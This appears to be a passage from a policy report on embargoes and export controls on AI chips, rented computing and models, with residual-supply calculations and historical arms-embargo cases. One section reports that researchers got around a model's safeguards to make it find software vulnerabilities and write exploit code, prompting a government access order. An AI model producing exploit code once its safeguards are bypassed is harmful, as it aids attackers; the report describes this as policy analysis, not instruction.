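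On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill on rented computing, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, as well as their export, re-export and transfer, and punish violations. The Senate has its own version, but the bill has not become law.

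#### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026, before the Senate had acted, BIS released an interim final rule that adds section 744.24 to the regulations. The rule took effect on publication three days later, and BIS is collecting comments until 19 January 2027. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre in any country if they know that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of remote computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

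Total processing performance (TPP) is the US measure of chip speed: operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips in a group. An H100 has a TPP of roughly 15,800, so the threshold corresponds to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s,

or 95 servers with eight chips each. Faster chips reach it in smaller numbers. With a chip twice as fast as the H100, for example, 380 would be enough. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence as a low-volume order, which means over 1,500 H100s.

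The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones that pool their computing. The table shows how it would apply to a Russian company that rents H100s, assuming other customers use most of each data centre.

| H100s rented | Aggregate TPP | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 700 in one data centre | 11.1 million | No |
| 800 in one data centre | 12.6 million | Yes |
| 400 in each of two linked data centres | 12.6 million | Yes |
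| 700 in each of ten unconnected data centres | 11.1 million at each | No |

In the last case the company has 7,000 H100s without triggering section 744.24. It could not easily use them together to train one large model, but it could use them for work that consists of many separate tasks, such as searching drone footage. The company would also have to find data centres large enough for its 700 chips in each to be a minority, because BIS says that an older provision, section 744.23, already requires a licence when a D:5 company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing.

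The rule also covers indirect supply. Holland & Knight points to a passage about customers outside the D:5 countries who rent computing to train AI models for a D:5 company, or to provide models to one. If an AI developer in Europe sold a Russian company access to its model, whoever supplied chips to the developer's data centre could therefore face a licensing problem. This passage is the closest the rule comes to controlling model access. The rule also formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, the trained parameters of a model.

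The rule can also cover chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts providing restricted computing, BIS counts the change of use as an in-country transfer, and the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips. Data centres that were already providing such computing must get a licence within 90 days of the rule's effective date, or by 17 February 2027, to continue. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, if the exporter files a report.

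A separate part of the rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the use. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion from them unacceptable. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports on the buyers, products and quantities. These reports give BIS more paperwork to compare, but they are still suppliers' declarations.

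The US can loosen or tighten its export controls depending on how it views a buyer's role in a war. In July 2026 BIS upgraded the United Arab Emirates' status, partly because the country supported the US military operation Epic Fury, and allowed its government and certain companies to receive AI chips without a licence. The November rule requires a licence for the UAE unless only preapproved parties are involved.

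#### Whether BIS had the authority

The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS power over the export, re-export and transfer of items. The dispute is over whether that power covers how a foreign data centre uses chips once it has them.

BIS's position is strongest for new shipments, because the Act clearly covers sending hardware abroad and BIS has long made licences depend on how the buyer will use the goods. Its position is weaker for chips already installed. BIS says a transfer occurs when a data centre in Thailand accepts a new customer, even though the chips stay in the same building under the same owner. WilmerHale observes that the rule does not identify which prohibition existing data centres would violate by carrying on without a licence. The rule also does not define the "significant" computing that obliges them to apply, although BIS seems to have the 12 million threshold in mind.

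Critics can also point out that BIS advised companies for years that computing services were outside the regulations, and that it supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. This record makes it awkward for BIS to argue that Congress had already given it the powers the bill would add, though it isn't conclusive, since an agency may support a bill simply to remove doubt.

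In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Moloney (2025) argues in *BIS Meets Loper Bright* that this is a particular problem for agencies like BIS that rely on broad terms such as "national security". But the Export Control Reform Act exempts most BIS decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge agencies in court. A challenger would probably have to show that BIS had exceeded its powers, which is harder than showing that it had made a poor decision.

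### The order to Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department tried to control access to a model directly. Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

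At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could have access to either model, wherever they were and even if they worked for Anthropic. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone worldwide, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

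Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reason for it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the vulnerabilities in a demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known. It later reported that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found according to Amazon's report. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the government had based the order on its own evaluation of the risks. He also said that the letter had not gone through review by other departments, which the law did not require (S&P Global, 2026).

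#### The two legal grounds

The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese buyers. BIS had never used one to bar every foreigner from a product.

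The letter cited two legal grounds:

- **Section 4817(b)(1)**, a provision of the Export Control Reform Act, allows the Commerce Department to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- **Section 744.22(b)** of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

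The military intelligence ground does not fit a worldwide order. A licence requirement for users in Russia could plausibly rest on it, but the letter also applied to a Canadian accountant. This objection would be much weaker against an embargo on a single country at war, if that country was on the list.

Both grounds also depend on whether a person who uses a model over a network has received an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that they have. The regulations treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. But a user of Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer, without seeing the weights or the source code. BIS stated in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release, and it has classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

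The government's best reply concerns distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. If users can copy much of a model's ability this way, access begins to look like a transfer of technology. In response, the essay compares distillation to reconstructing source code from a compiled program. Programmers can sometimes do this, yet the regulations do not treat giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

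The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has also suggested that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item, such as instructions for building a missile component. This theory would not support a ban on all use, and the June letter did not rely on it. A control on the weights would not support such a ban either because, as Lawfare pointed out, the weights never leave the provider's servers when someone uses the model over a network.

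Sanctions law may be a better basis for an embargo on a state at war. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services and do not depend on calling a service an export. But the statute behind them forbids restrictions on "informational materials", and a provider or customer could argue that a model's answers qualify.

#### How the order ended

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the US government in Washington to have the order cancelled. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes.

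Three days later Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies could now use that model, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The exemptions did not cover Fable 5.

On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and access returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. In his letter, Lutnick recorded the company's commitments to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. He also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed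 or Anthropic broke its commitments.

Legion then dropped its lawsuit (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Spencer Fane, Legion's law firm, maintains that the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI without warning, evidence or process. No court answered that question, so the government could still send a similar letter and face the same objections.

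The order is the closest precedent for an embargo on model access, although it was aimed at a security flaw and did not single out a state at war. It succeeded in stopping supply, since within hours no foreigner had authorised access to either model, but only by cutting off all the permitted users too. A government could hardly keep that up for the length of a war, so a lasting embargo would need a way to tell barred users from permitted ones. The order also did not affect other models, some of which could do the work that had caused the alarm.

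### Three bills in the annual defence package

Congress may soon put parts of the chip controls into statute. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include three bills in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Eastland, who reported the decision for Bloomberg, wrote that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed.

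- **The AI Overwatch Act** would block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, one generation newer than the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also includes provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres.
- **The MATCH Act** would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. US officials would first negotiate with allies and then apply the controls to foreign companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML. A late change allows these companies to service restricted machines with US permission, where an earlier version banned it.
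- **The Chip Security Act** would direct the Commerce Department to require that exported AI chips have a way to track their location or monitor inventories.

None of the three is law yet. Both chambers must still pass the defence bill and the president must sign it, though Congress has passed one every year for half a century. The administration can still lobby for changes. Nvidia, with White House backing, got a similar measure removed from last year's bill.

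The AI Overwatch Act could settle part of the dispute over BIS's authority, because Congress would be approving limits on remote access. But if the final text covers only Chinese AI companies, control of computing rented by Russian or Iranian customers would still depend on BIS's reading of the 2018 Act. The Chip Security Act would add a form of monitoring, which the current system mostly lacks. Nvidia and other companies have objected that chip tracking is untested and may not be technically feasible.

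### What legal doubt costs an embargo

A lawsuit can weaken an embargo even if the government wins, because a judge may suspend a rule while the case continues. A state at war could use a suspension of a few months to buy or rent what it needed. Suppliers may be slow to sue. Anthropic thought the June order was wrong but complied at once, since violations of export law can bring criminal penalties. A customer brought the challenge, and the November rule has created many more possible challengers among data centre operators and the companies that rent from them.

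Rules that an agency makes alone are also easy for it to withdraw. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed company, which it said closed a significant loophole. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the change from 10 November, and BIS extended the suspension a year later. Miller & Chevalier attributes the suspension to trade negotiations with China. Nobody had shown that the rule was unlawful, so clearer legal authority would not have prevented its suspension. But a ban written into statute would be harder to give up in negotiations, which is an argument for the AI Overwatch Act's fixed period of 18 months.

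Suppliers who are unsure what the law requires may do too little to comply. During the year when the law on sales to Chinese subsidiaries abroad was in doubt, a company could sell to them and argue that no rule forbade it. BIS now says that section 744.23 has always covered chips bought on behalf of D:5 companies, and it tells anyone who read the section more narrowly to report their own violations. Some will, but a company that believes its reading was correct has reason not to, and BIS then learns less about where the chips went.

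Uncertainty can also lead suppliers to restrict access too widely, as when Anthropic shut out its American customers. Foreign customers who lose a service without warning have a reason to look for one that Washington cannot switch off. *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026), by the British law firm Bristows, expected the June order to strengthen the case in Brussels for European cloud and AI providers. It also cited US controls on encryption software in the 1990s, which failed because strong encryption became freely available around the world. The comparison is imperfect, since encryption software ran on ordinary computers, while the most capable AI models usually need a data centre and their providers can refuse access. But open-weight models keep improving, and US export law can no longer easily cut off customers who move to one, or to a provider with no American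 chips.

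## What happens when some suppliers keep selling

Without a UN embargo, usually only some suppliers stop selling. How much still reaches the belligerent depends mainly on whether the remaining suppliers can replace what the others withhold.

### Residual supply

A simple formula gives the supply that remains after an embargo:

residual supply = others' former sales + others' spare capacity + leakage × abstainers' former sales

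The abstainers are the suppliers who stop selling to the target. Spare capacity is the extra amount the other suppliers are able and willing to send to the target, either by producing more or by diverting supply from other customers. Total sales to the target cannot exceed its demand.

Suppose a state at war wants 100 units a year. It used to get 80 from suppliers who now abstain and 20 from others, who can supply 30 more. A quarter of the abstainers' former sales still leaks through. The state would then get 20 + 30 + (0.25 × 80) = 70 units. With no spare capacity and no leakage, it would get 20.

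| Situation | Others' former sales | Spare capacity | Leaked | Residual supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 20 | 30 | 20 | 70 |
| No leakage | 20 | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| No spare capacity | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Neither | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Spare capacity of 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 100 (capped) |
| Half of the others join | 10 | 15 | 22.5 | 47.5 |

In the starting example, 50 of the 70 units arrive without anyone breaking a rule. Perfect verification and enforcement could remove only the 20 that leak. Persuading half of the suppliers still selling to join would remove 22.5, even if the new abstainers' goods leaked at the same rate as the existing abstainers'.

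The formula leaves out price, quality and time. The remaining suppliers face less competition and can charge more, so a belligerent with a fixed budget may get fewer than 70 units. Their goods may also be worse, and if the 30 replacement units do only two-thirds as much work as the originals, effective supply is 60. Replacements also take time to arrive. If the spare capacity becomes available only after six months, the belligerent gets 55 units in the first year.

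### AI chips

The advanced AI chip industry is unusually concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's most advanced ones. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, apart from what China has begun to produce. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. An embargo that the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands all joined would therefore cover most of the world's earlier sales to almost any state at war.

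China is the main alternative, and Huawei is its largest maker of AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports a target of about 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips this year. The 950PR performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 8,000, about half that of an H100. The target therefore amounts to

750,000 × 8,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 380,000 H100-equivalents.

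Little of this is available abroad. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, told journalists in September 2026 that the company could not meet demand even in China. Huawei supplies several countries where demand is very strong, but Xu called the volume "quite limited" (Huawei, 2026). Chinese customers are placing enormous orders. *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, in The Straits Times, reports that DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of the related 950DT chips in one data centre. It also reports that Huawei is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt.

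A supplier with a waiting list can still move one customer to the front, and a government can tell it to. One percent of Huawei's target is 7,500 chips, or about 3,800 H100-equivalents. The Chinese market would barely notice the loss, but it is five times the amount of rented computing at which the November 2026 US rule starts to require a licence. Whether Huawei supplies a smaller state at war therefore depends more on politics than on production capacity. If China itself were at war, a foreign embargo on finished chips could not stop Huawei's supply, because it would be domestic.

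The replacements would be worse. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* lists the 950PR's memory bandwidth as 1.6 terabytes per second, a third of that of Nvidia's 2023 H200. Tom's Hardware also expects Huawei's large clusters to deliver far less computing per watt, which would hurt a country whose power stations are under attack. The belligerent would also have to adapt software written for Nvidia chips, though it may have less of this work to do if it uses Chinese AI models, since DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips before releasing it.

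Suppliers that join an embargo can also limit what non-participants can make. Huawei depends on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which has no EUV machines and gets substantially fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does. Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, compete for much of the same factory capacity. Controls on chipmaking equipment therefore leave China with less spare capacity to supply any other country. This effect may not last, because SMIC aims to make 100,000 advanced wafers a month after a fivefold expansion over two years, and half a million by 2030. If it comes close, an embargo that worked against a belligerent in 2026 might fail against the same country a few years later.

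Rented computing is easier to replace than hardware, because a data centre that already has chips can take on a new customer almost at once. Huawei's small export volume understates this kind of supply, since a state at war could rent Ascend chips that never leave China.

### Models and the open-weight limit

A state at war that loses access to every closed model can still download the best open-weight one. An embargo by closed providers can therefore set it back by no more than their lead over open-weight developers. If today's best open-weight model matches the best closed model of three months ago, the embargo sets the state back by three months at most.

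Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lead on an index that combines several benchmarks. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

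Other measurements give a longer lead, particularly for some abilities that matter in war:

| Source | What it compared | Closed models' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber ability, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber ability, recent models | 4–7 months |

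The general figure from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, is an average for the most capable open-weight models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model for cyber ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested the slightly older GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI had measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed.

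Public benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open-weight models, because developers can tune a model to tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed closed ones by 8–10 months on private benchmarks and 4–6 months on public ones. Raschka also notes that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. But a belligerent loses only what it could otherwise have bought, so unreleased models do not count towards the effect of an embargo on ordinary customers.

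The limit also depends on the belligerent being able to run the model it downloads. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, takes up about 1.56 terabytes. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a configuration published by Mozilla uses 64 or more AI chips to serve Kimi K3. In Mozilla's data, the best open-weight model of any size scored three points below the top of an index, while the best one that fits on one server scored 10 points below. An embargo on models is therefore stronger if the belligerent is also short of chips, and weaker if a company in a non-participating country will run the model for it.

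An army can also retrain an open-weight model on its own data and use it for work that a closed provider would refuse. For some tasks that may be worth more than three months of general progress.

#### If China restricts its models

Chinese developers publish most of the leading open-weight models, so the limit depends heavily on Chinese policy. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the draft would require a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any one of three tests:

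- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, safety or usage.

By 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have passed the first test, but four, including Kimi K3, had passed the second. The ranking test could cover many more models, because the draft does not specify whose rankings count.

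The exemptions would still give a belligerent most of what it wants. The draft does not cover weights that are already public, or access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. For new open-source work, the commerce ministry promises automatic licences, which let an export go ahead once the developer has registered it. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the same procedure would apply to computing centres that Chinese companies build and run overseas. Those centres could add to the spare computing capacity available to rent. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than three weeks after the draft appeared.

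The draft would still let the Chinese government join an embargo on models later, by refusing licences instead of granting them automatically. The government could not recall models already published, but their value would decline as closed models improved. By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release and 93 days behind 29 days later. If nobody published better weights, the closed providers' lead would grow by about a day every day, so an embargo that began by denying three months of progress would deny fifteen months after a year. But every capable developer would have to refrain from publishing them, including American ones such as Amazon.

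### Four past cases

#### France and Israel, 1967

France was Israel's main supplier of combat aircraft when President de Gaulle announced an embargo on 2 June 1967, three days before the Six-Day War. The embargo did not affect the fighting, because Israel already had its French aircraft and the war ended before new deliveries would have mattered. But France never delivered 50 Mirage 5 jets Israel had ordered, and it tightened the embargo in January 1969 after an Israeli raid on Beirut airport.

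The United States had ample spare capacity. In 1966 it had agreed to sell Israel Skyhawk attack aircraft, and it began delivering them at the end of 1967. The more powerful Phantoms followed in September 1969. France had therefore delayed a top-line replacement for the Mirage by about two years, but the Phantom was in many ways the better aircraft. Israel also started building its own version of the Mirage, and at Christmas 1969 its crews sailed five embargoed missile boats out of Cherbourg under cover of a sale to a Norwegian company. France lost a major customer and most of its influence over Israeli arms.

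#### Operation Staunch

When its war with Iraq began in 1980, Iran had an air force that the United States had built but no longer supplied. From 1983, American diplomats ran Operation Staunch, a campaign to persuade other governments to stop selling arms to Iran. Many Western governments restricted their sales, but China and North Korea became important suppliers, and private dealers sold Iran spare parts at high prices.

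The United States also violated its own campaign to stop arms sales to Iran. In 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration secretly sold Iran more than 2,000 anti-tank missiles, some of them through Israel. For one batch of 1,000, the middlemen collected $10 million and paid the US government $3.7 million. When the sales became public in November 1986, they weakened the American case for asking other countries not to sell.

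Iran kept fighting until 1988, so Operation Staunch failed to stop supply. It did better at raising the price and lowering the quality of the arms Iran could buy. Iran struggled to keep its American aircraft flying and found no supplier of comparable ones, while Iraq bought modern jets from the Soviet Union and France. Iran's shortage of money after oil prices collapsed in 1986 also contributed to these problems.

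#### Arms for Israel, 2024–2025

Several governments restricted arms exports to Israel during the war in Gaza. Canada stopped approving new permits in early 2024, and Britain suspended about 30 of its roughly 350 export licences that September. Slovenia and Spain announced wider embargoes in 2025. But according to SIPRI, the United States supplied 66 percent of Israel's imports of major arms in 2020–24, Germany 33 percent and Italy about 1 percent. If the countries that stop selling provided only 1 percent of a buyer's supply, the buyer keeps at least 99 percent, even if no other seller replaces them and no goods evade the embargo.

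Germany was a large enough supplier for its embargo to matter. In August 2025 it stopped approving exports of equipment that Israel could use in Gaza, but it ended the suspension in November. Its past deliveries had been mainly warships, which the suspension hardly affected. The United States held back one shipment of heavy bombs in May 2024 but otherwise kept supplying Israel.

Market share can understate a supplier's importance. British companies make about 15 percent of each F-35 fighter by value, including parts that no other company could quickly supply. Britain exempted components for the international F-35 programme from its suspension of arms exports to Israel, arguing that a halt would disrupt the whole fleet. It therefore kept supplying the goods that Israel would have found hardest to replace. ASML's sales are likewise a small part of the chip industry's total, but no other company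 can make its most advanced machines.

#### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft (2025) said that its terms of service prohibited storing data from mass surveillance of civilians, and on 15 August it opened a review with an outside law firm. On 25 September the company's president, Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled a set of services", including cloud storage and AI, to a unit of the defence ministry.

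By then Unit 8200 had apparently moved the recordings out of a Dutch data centre. It seems to have done so within days of the first article, according to the Guardian's account, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented, so it is not certain that Amazon took the data.

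The 50 days between the article and the cutoff gave the unit ample warning, and several large companies can provide storage. Microsoft's cutoff was also narrow. The company kept supplying cybersecurity services to Israel, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025), and Amnesty International notes that it still sold other products to the defence ministry, including for military purposes. The case is good evidence that a customer can move ordinary cloud work quickly, but weaker evidence about an embargo on the most advanced AI chips or models, which have fewer substitutes.

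### Whether partial abstention is futile

Opponents of one-sided embargoes argue that if one supplier refuses to sell, another will, so the first loses business without protecting anyone. They can add that refusing makes matters worse in the long run, because the first supplier loses whatever influence it had, as France did, and its competitors use the new revenue to expand. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, while Nvidia's chief executive says his company's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero.

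Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a different case against relying on chip controls, arguing that developers can get better results from fewer chips by improving their algorithms, as DeepSeek did. In the formula, this lowers demand instead of raising supply. If the belligerent from the first example could do the same work with 50 units, the other suppliers could provide everything it needs, even with no leakage. But a state at war may use the better algorithms to do more work with all the chips it can get, and its enemy can adopt the same algorithms while keeping all its chips.

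The futility argument is strongest where other suppliers have plenty of equivalent goods to sell, as with cloud storage. It is currently weak for advanced AI chips, because the main alternative supplier cannot meet its own country's demand. It also leaves out the time replacement takes. Israel, for example, waited two years for its Phantom jets.

Delaying a state's access to AI can help its opponent if the opponent uses the time. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software in the roughly five months before a comparable open-weight model appeared. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its restrictions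 helped. Still, a similar delay could give the embargoed state's opponent time to repair its networks. It would help much less in a war that lasted for years, once both sides had equally capable models.

Governments also refuse to supply a state at war to signal disapproval, and Brzoska points out that arms embargoes cost them relatively little. A supplier may also refuse because it does not want to contribute to a war it considers wrong. Neither reason depends on reducing supply, so evidence that the goods arrived anyway does not refute them.

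The most important response is to recruit the remaining suppliers, because this can turn partial abstention into something closer to a full embargo. Embargoes with more participants also did better in Brzoska's statistics. The United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls the next year after American pressure. A government that still sells to the target would find it hard to ask others to stop, as Operation Staunch showed. Allies also need to believe that the policy will last, and Chatham House describes recent American policy on chip exports as inconsistent.

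The last suppliers to join an embargo are the hardest to recruit, because each supplier that stops selling leaves a larger market for the rest. In the starting example, sales by the suppliers outside the embargo rise from 20 units to 50, probably at higher prices. A government that wants them to stop must offer something worth more than those sales, or threaten something they value more. The United States can threaten to withhold its technology from many chip companies, but China has spent years reducing its dependence on that technology.

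## What past arms embargoes achieved, with and without monitoring

Most of the evidence on how suppliers respond to an embargo comes from the arms trade. The UN Security Council imposed two binding arms embargoes between 1945 and 1989, on Rhodesia and South Africa, and 27 between 1990 and 2006. Some had almost no monitoring, while others had warships offshore or inspectors inside the target country. Comparing them gives some idea of how much verification contributes, though they also differ in many other ways.

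### What happened to arms supplies

Fruchart and colleagues, from SIPRI and Uppsala University, examined all 27 embargoes. To study arms flows, they did case studies of 17 embargoes, looking for changes in the target's suppliers and in the types and amounts of arms supplied. They also considered the target's stocks, its own arms industry, its access to the black market, any other sanctions on it and how much it wanted to buy. For example, a target with full arsenals may import little even if the embargo is useless. The data were poor for small arms and ammunition, which probably made up most of the illegal supply in many of these cases.

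They concluded that the embargoes had not stopped small arms and ammunition from reaching those under embargo. The closest to an exception was the embargo on Haiti's military junta in 1993–94. Researchers broadly agree that no unauthorised arms arrived, although some alleged that US agencies had armed paramilitary groups. Conditions there were unusually favourable. Haiti has only one land border, warships patrolled its coast, and the embargo lasted just 15 months before American troops arrived and the junta gave up power.

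In five cases, including Haiti and Sierra Leone, the Security Council wanted to restore or strengthen a legitimate government. Sierra Leone's junta reportedly received arms by air in the autumn of 1997, around the time the embargo began. Foreign troops removed the juntas in both countries, so neither case shows that an embargo alone can force a government out.

Six embargoes concerned terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. Most of their targets had little interest in importing rifles or tanks, so low arms imports are weak evidence that the embargoes worked. The targets often wanted things that were harder to monitor. Libya, for example, kept its links with the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network while under embargo.

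The other 16 embargoes aimed to end armed conflicts, and 13 of them were on African targets. Brokers and corrupt officials used forged or misleading paperwork to move surplus weapons, often from Europe. In West Africa, the embargoes never raised the cost of small arms enough to make the warring parties seek a lasting settlement, but they did cause shortages. Charles Taylor's forces in Liberia held little ammunition and needed regular deliveries, and in the early 1990s they suffered military setbacks around the times their shipments were seized. Peace talks also tended to coincide with ammunition shortages, and fighting restarted when supplies resumed.

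In August 2003, West African peacekeepers seized another shipment reportedly meant for Taylor, by then Liberia's president. He left office that month. His opponents had kept receiving supplies during the battle for the capital, so the embargo probably hurt him partly because more got through to them than to him.

Large weapons were easier to stop. In 2000 Liberia's president, Charles Taylor, tried to buy two helicopter gunships from Kyrgyzstan through a broker in Guinea, using Guinean end-user certificates and a detour to Slovakia for repairs. One reportedly left Slovakia that August, but Slovak authorities detained the other in February 2001. A month later, Moldova's security services stopped the same broker from delivering two transport helicopters. National authorities stopped these deliveries without the UN's monitoring bodies, though UN investigators later worked out how the scheme had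 operated.

### Whether targets changed their conduct

The researchers also tested whether targets moved closer to doing what the Security Council demanded. They assessed each embargo year by year, using indicators that depended on its aim. For embargoes concerning terrorism or weapons of mass destruction, they looked at the target's statements and actions. For those concerning threats to a legitimate government, they looked at statements and violence against civilians. For those concerning armed conflicts, they looked at deaths and other signs of fighting, and at whether the parties carried out peace agreements.

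Conduct improved in 25 percent of the 127 yearly observations. The table excludes embargoes aimed at terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Conduct improved in 29 of the remaining 100 observations. The figures in the last column were calculated by subtraction from the published totals.

| Condition during the year | Improved when present | Improved when absent |
|---|---|---|
| Special UN monitoring or enforcement bodies | 17 of 53 (32%) | 12 of 47 (26%) |
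| Target had little uncontrolled access across borders | 20 of 55 (36%) | 9 of 45 (20%) |
| UN peacekeepers in the country | 24 of 51 (47%) | 5 of 49 (10%) |

The difference between years with and without a monitoring body is small enough to be due to chance. It disappears when embargoes imposed over terrorism and weapons of mass destruction are included, with improvement in 24 percent of monitored years and 26 percent of the others. Iraq helps explain this, because it had UN inspectors for much of the 1990s but the researchers did not judge its conduct satisfactory in any year.

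Peacekeepers appeared to make a much larger difference, and arms flows were also lower where they were present. They can watch roads and airfields and sometimes confiscate weapons. But the UN tends to send them where the parties have already agreed to stop fighting, so Fruchart and colleagues do not conclude that peacekeepers caused the improvement. Some peacekeepers weakened the embargoes. West African troops in Liberia and Sierra Leone helped arm the factions they preferred, and armed groups elsewhere stole or seized peacekeepers' weapons.

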